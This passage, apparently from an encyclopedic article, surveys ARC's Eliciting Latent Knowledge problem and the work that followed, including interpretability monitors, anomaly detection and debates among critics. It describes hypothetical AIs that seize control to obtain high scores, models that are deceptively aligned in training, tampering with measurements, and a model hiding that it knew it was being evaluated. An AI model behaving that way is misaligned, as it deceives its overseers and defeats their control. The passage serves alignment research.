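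*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the original problem. The researchers trained three families of models to use secret information but refuse to reveal it when asked directly. The secret was a word such as "gold" in one family, a coded instruction in another, and the user's gender in the third. Auditors then tried to discover the secrets. Many of their techniques, some of which inspected the models' internal activity, substantially improved their success rate. The researchers could score the auditors because they had planted the secrets. A word like "gold" has an obvious human meaning, so the tests do not address a predictor with alien concepts.

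Two studies from 2023 used related designs. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers could often recover the right answer from the models' internal activity. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Fabien Roger and colleagues built text datasets in which several measurements could look good either because the outcome was good or because of tampering. Their detection methods beat simple baselines on most datasets but did not achieve perfect scores.

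Anthropic researchers have since built a system that resembles the most common prize proposal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a language model to describe the model's activations in words and another copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction closer to the original. The descriptions grew more informative during training for all three Claude models tested. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

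Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. ARC's counterexample about hidden information therefore applies, since text could help the second copy without meaning what it appears to mean. The descriptions read plausibly, but this is weak evidence against the problem because a human simulator's answers would also be plausible. The team also checked its case studies with independent methods, which provides stronger evidence.

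Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team wants such tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what it writes. The team has found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but is making progress in turning internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this work in production, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

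## Why ARC called the problem central to alignment

Researchers often divide alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that people would be glad to see an AI maximise. Inner alignment means making sure the trained AI pursues that goal, including in situations that did not arise in training. Christiano and colleagues argued that a worst-case solution to ELK might complete a plan for outer alignment and would probably help with inner alignment. They also argued that AI developers will have to solve the problem in practice or find a way around it.

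### A plan for outer alignment

To illustrate the plan, Christiano and colleagues imagine that baking cakes is the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI. Their AI, Cakey, is scored from 1 to 10 on each cake it bakes. Once it is clever enough, it launches a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces people to rate every cake a 10 forever. The coup is an excellent way to get high scores, so the problem is the goal itself rather than a failure to train Cakey to pursue it. An AI rewarded for results that look good to people can also earn that reward by taking control of the people.

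The plan is to obtain the knowledge Cakey would have gained without training an AI to maximise cake scores:

1. Search for instructions that would let people, helped by AI assistants, bake cakes as good as Cakey's. This step uses imitative generalization.
2. Solve ELK, so that people can understand what those instructions imply. The best instructions may amount to "run this physics simulation", which people could follow without knowing what the simulation shows about anything they care about, such as whether anyone is still alive.
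3. Have the same people score possible futures, using both the simulation and the translation. They would favour futures that keep people safe, leave options open and let later generations decide what to aim for.
4. Train a reward model to predict these scores, and use it to train a new AI.

If ELK were solved, the people scoring that future could find out what had happened to its inhabitants instead of seeing only a world full of perfect scores, so the new AI would have no reason to copy Cakey's coup.

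Christiano and colleagues believed that ELK contained much of the difficulty of the whole plan. They argued part of this claim in detail, using the SmartVault to show how people who score futures by appearance can end up rewarding deception. They gave less support for the claim that the other steps are easier. They based it on their own search for hard cases, described the plan only in outline, and expected many problems in every step.

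### Why plain questions might be enough

Scoring futures seems to require an AI that can answer "How good are the consequences of this plan?" Narrow elicitation can't produce an answer, and Christiano and colleagues hoped to avoid asking the question.

Their alternative is a chain of delegation. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock a door. Its owner asks what will happen to them by tomorrow in each case, and learns that they will miss a meal if the door stays unlocked. The owner therefore prefers to let the version of themselves who got fed make later decisions. The AI predicts whom that person would choose to trust next, and so on through a long series of choices. It then takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best. This kind of approach, which philosophers call indirect normativity, defines a goal through a process for working out what is good, without specifying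 the answer in advance.

The AI would mainly need to keep people safe and acquire resources they could use once they had made up their minds. It would not have to predict the opinions of distant generations in detail. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that an AI seeking power for itself would face a similar planning problem, because it would be gathering resources for future copies of itself. They also thought that borderline cases would rarely matter, because if it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

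A mistake at any link could send the chain off course. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" answers that people already take this risk by living from one day to the next. It treats manipulation as a harder problem. In its example, a marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement for one viewer, who decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. No single day looks wrong, so plain questions would not reveal the manipulation.

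To catch this manipulation, ARC would compare the viewer with versions of the same person who saw other advertisements. Nearly all of them would dislike the paperclip outcome, which makes the one exception suspicious. But if most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, the test could flag ordinary air as suspicious too. The AI would then also need a rule favouring the conditions people are adapted to. It would also have to work out what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently, a problem ARC thought might remain unsolved even after ELK was solved.

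ARC nevertheless saw "a good chance" that narrow elicitation would be enough, and in 2022 Christiano still thought this part fairly unlikely to be the plan's weakest link. This optimism rests mostly on hope. ARC offered a sketch with several repairs, and said most readers should study narrow questions simply because they are the sensible place to start.

### A model that behaves well only in training

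Even if the cake plan produced a perfect reward, the new AI might not pursue it. It could be deceptively aligned, meaning it has some other goal and behaves well during training so that it gets deployed. An AI that sincerely pursued the reward would behave the same way in training, so the two would have the same loss.

Developers face the same difficulty when they train a reporter, since a human simulator gives the same answers in training as an honest reporter. In both cases they need something besides the loss, such as a penalty, to favour the honest model. Christiano and colleagues therefore expected techniques for ELK to be directly useful against deceptive alignment. They also hoped that developers could sometimes use imitative generalization to learn what an agent knows without training the agent.

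Researchers have since used causal diagrams of an agent and its training to prove that no training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Both problems share this difficulty, so the theorem supports the comparison, but it doesn't show that one penalty would work for both. For example, ARC's penalty on late variables relies on a predictor computing what happened to the diamond before it computes the footage. An agent deciding whether to betray its developers may have no similar order of computation for a penalty to use.

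### What optimists assume

Christiano and colleagues thought that people who expect alignment to go well usually make one of two assumptions. Some assume that ELK will be easy, perhaps because models trained on easy questions will keep answering honestly or because interpretability tools will reveal their latent knowledge. Others assume that weaker AIs, which people can oversee by dividing tasks into pieces small enough to check, will be enough to solve alignment before ELK becomes a serious problem.

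No one ARC had spoken to expected humanity to do well if ELK was a real problem and remained unsolved. An AI might then build a complicated factory in Tanzania, and the AI's owners would have no way to tell whether the factory was making drones to kill everyone.

This argument is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on the cake plan, but it also proves less, since nobody needs a worst-case solution if either optimistic assumption is right. ARC replied that theory would still be useful, because experimenters could use it to learn which failures to look for, and developers could use it to judge how far to trust methods that divide up tasks.

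### What ELK leaves out, and the 2021 forecasts

Part of ELK's appeal for ARC was that work could begin without first settling many of the questions that occupied other alignment theorists:

- how to deal with the complexity and inconsistency of human values
- what powerful optimisers have an incentive to do
- what "agency" means, or "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to accept correction
- how to make an AI optimise less aggressively, and what happens when it pursues a flawed measure of success
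- how to design a philosophically competent reasoner
- how to define counterfactuals or choose a decision theory
- how to define honesty, or what it means to understand a model

ARC expected some of these questions to come up again once it had a concrete case in which the answer mattered. Counterfactuals had already come up again in its discussion of manipulation.

ARC was optimistic about ELK because of the methods it had tried. It first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that favoured the direct translator. By the time it published, several of its penalties seemed to deal with the simplest version of that difficulty, and it was no longer sure that a fundamental obstacle existed. Christiano forecast a 50% chance of a worst-case solution and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC also hoped that by the end of 2022 it would be much closer to solving the problem,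 or at least to understanding its difficulty. That hope was easier to meet, since a good explanation of failure would count.

### Objections to the claim

Akash Wasil, who writes about alignment, objected to judging proposals by a single failure instead of by how likely they are to work. The objection is a good one for a company that must choose a method this year. If one method has a 90% chance of working and another 50%, both fail ARC's standard, so the company can't use it to pick the better one.

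Christiano and colleagues defended the worst-case standard as a research method. They partly agreed with the many machine learning researchers who had told them that alignment theory lacks good feedback. But they argued that a clear counterexample provides some by showing that a particular idea fails and why, and that the standard lets researchers study failures that current models are too weak to exhibit. For practical use, they recommended combining methods even though each had failed in the worst case.

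Nate Soares of MIRI agreed that ELK was hard but doubted that it was the right problem to work on. He argued in 2022 that an AI's most dangerous gains in ability might not come from gradient descent. Human abilities grew slowly through evolution and then very quickly through culture, and an AI might likewise start improving in some way that its developers could not easily correct. A reporter trained on the AI's earlier concepts might then stop working. A reporter able to follow such an alien mind might need to be so intelligent that aligning it would be a second problem.

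Christiano replied that ARC already considered other sources of new ability, including searches inside the model, competition among its internal patterns, and deliberate attempts to think better. He said that aligning an internal search looked much like aligning gradient descent, and that an aligned AI deliberately choosing new ways to think would try to choose safe ones. He added that developers could update the reporter after each step of training, starting from a version that had worked one step earlier, so it would not have to decode a finished alien mind. He asked Soares to describe a specific kind of reasoning for which all this would fail.

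Another commenter objected that describing the danger precisely might be the hard part. Christiano answered that a useful example need not be formal, as long as it shows how a particular method would fail. That is a reasonable demand for a research programme, but Soares's prediction could be correct even if nobody can yet give such an example. Christiano also conceded that competition among internal patterns was potentially trickier than internal search, and he gave work on it a fairly low priority.

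A critic who approached ELK through logic argued that it consists of two separate projects: automating science, so that the reporter gives true answers, and automating interpretability, so that the reporter reveals what the predictor believes. The critic favoured interpretability, and warned that training on labelled answers could produce a reporter that mistranslates the predictor's variables. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. A reporter could therefore adopt an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes the labellers' answers true, even if "diamond" then refers to the predictor's variable for eggs.

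ARC's definition of the problem already addresses part of this, because it covers only what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues had tried to get better labels by automating science, but this led them back to ontology identification. The critic proposed training the reporter on interpretability experts' work, starting with small parts of the network, but acknowledged that the reporter would also learn the experts' systematic mistakes.

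The same critic objected to narrow elicitation with an example. In 1763, nobody knew that "jade" referred to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that only jadeite will turn out to matter to people, and a plan turns the jadeite in a vault into nephrite. If the owners ask whether the jade is still there, "yes" is a correct answer to the question as they understand it. ARC would leave the matter to the owners' better-informed descendants, but by then the jadeite would be gone.

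In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio argues that safety may not require a full solution to ELK. He would train a predictor on text that separates established facts ("X is true") from reports of what people have written ("someone wrote X"). People could then query it about the facts directly and get the answer true, false or unknown. He argues that with enough data and computing power, the predictor's confident answers would be trustworthy, although it might still answer "unknown" even when it had learned enough to answer true or false. Operators would block a plan unless the predictor was confident that the probability of harm was below some limit.

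This asks for less than ELK does, since a cautious refusal to answer is acceptable, but it still depends on the predictor using words as people do. When an audience member asked which part might be hardest, Bengio named a possibility close to the problem ARC had called central, that the meaning of the predictor's variables would drift. This possibility could not be completely ruled out.

### From translation to explanation

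In November 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, 2022), which reports joint work with Xu, proposed a different approach to the vault. Researchers would ask whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. They would first collect cases in which the diamond really is safe and explain how the predictor's internal computation leads it to forecast an image of a diamond. For a new plan, they would then check whether the same explanation still accounts for the forecast.

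The normal explanation might be that the camera receives light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same between frames. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies. People could notice this without finding the predictor's equivalent of the word "diamond".

Christiano gave a simpler test case in the Game of Life, where a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally, moving one cell every four steps. If one glider crosses the 50 cells between sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75), the sensors go off 200 steps apart. Two separate gliders could produce the same readings by coincidence. A successful detector would distinguish the two cases by how the model arrived at its prediction.

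The approach could also help with inner alignment. A deceptive model might predict accurately to survive training, then give false predictions after deployment to help a robot rebellion. The false predictions would come from a different mechanism, so a detector might flag them. However, ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible.

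Christiano also pointed out a possible obstacle to all the penalties in the 2021 report. If no efficient procedure can recognise tampering inside a predictor, a loss that rewards honest answers won't help, because gradient descent cannot learn a procedure that doesn't exist. Similarly, rewarding a model for identifying primes would be useless if there were no efficient test for them. By the end of 2022, ARC had not found a solution, but it better understood why one might be out of reach, which arguably met the more modest of its 2021 hopes.

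Early experiments with anomaly detection gave mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested many detectors on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

ARC has since made anomaly detection an optional part of its plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which an ARC researcher wrote in a personal capacity, describes the work as "mostly on the back burner" and reports that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC now wants to analyse a model's internal computation to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The estimate should not rely on the model behaving similarly in tested and untested cases.

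The researcher illustrates this with the problem of estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. In the example, someone checks 100 numbers and 60 of them score +1.

- Sampling assumes that the remaining numbers resemble these 100, and gives (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2.
- A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the two scores are about equally common and that one number's score reveals nothing about another's. It adds only what the checks established, and gives (60 − 40)/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

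The mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong if its starting argument is wrong. ARC hopes that someone could then find a better argument and add it to the estimate. ARC already has a method that outperforms sampling, on average, for simple networks with random parameters. Trained networks are much harder because training gives them a lot of structure, and the ARC researcher acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of that kind.

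### The dispute over ARC's new plan

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center drew attention to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there who had become very sceptical of its plans. One of his main worries was about what an explanation can assume. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the words occur together in its training data, and there may be no deeper reason to find. But if an explanation can also assume that the model behaves well when asked, it could miss deception.

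Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from the outside world, preferably simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, whereas a statement that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. The new position answers the objection in principle, though Christiano acknowledged that separating facts about the data from the workings of the model still required real work.

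Matolcsi also asked what would happen if the vault's AI built another AI to do its job. Christiano agreed that an aligned AI might fail to align its successor. ARC's methods are meant for current kinds of AI, and Christiano did not promise that they would make every later system safe.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, announced a return as executive director in August and presented the programme as a backup in case existing methods fail. The programme rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have discovered many surprising patterns by hand and later explained them by hand, so gradient descent might be able to find explanations for the behaviours it finds. Christiano gives the second bet less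 than even odds.

ARC's most ambitious goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that testing cannot. Christiano estimates that success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the chance of failure, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce that risk from 20% to 19.6%.

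Much of the 2021 reasoning survives in this programme. ARC still thinks that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about what a model will do later, and it still looks inside the model for better evidence. The ARC researcher also favours an AI that, much as in the 2021 plan, keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to the user's future self, but calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. The plan no longer depends on ELK. ARC now puts most of its effort into explaining how networks work, and training a reporter to translate a predictor's knowledge into English is no longer a main goal.

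Christiano's forecasts from the two periods concern different events:

| Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | A worst-case solution to ELK is possible | Perhaps 50% |
| December 2021 | Major progress on ELK within a year changes ARC's picture | 25% |
| August 2026 | Existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman | 20–30% |
| August 2026 | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers' work obsolete | About 10% |

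The 10% estimate concerns a different technical goal and, unlike the 50% estimate, has a deadline and depends on who finds the solution. The lower figure therefore does not mean that Christiano has become more pessimistic about ELK.
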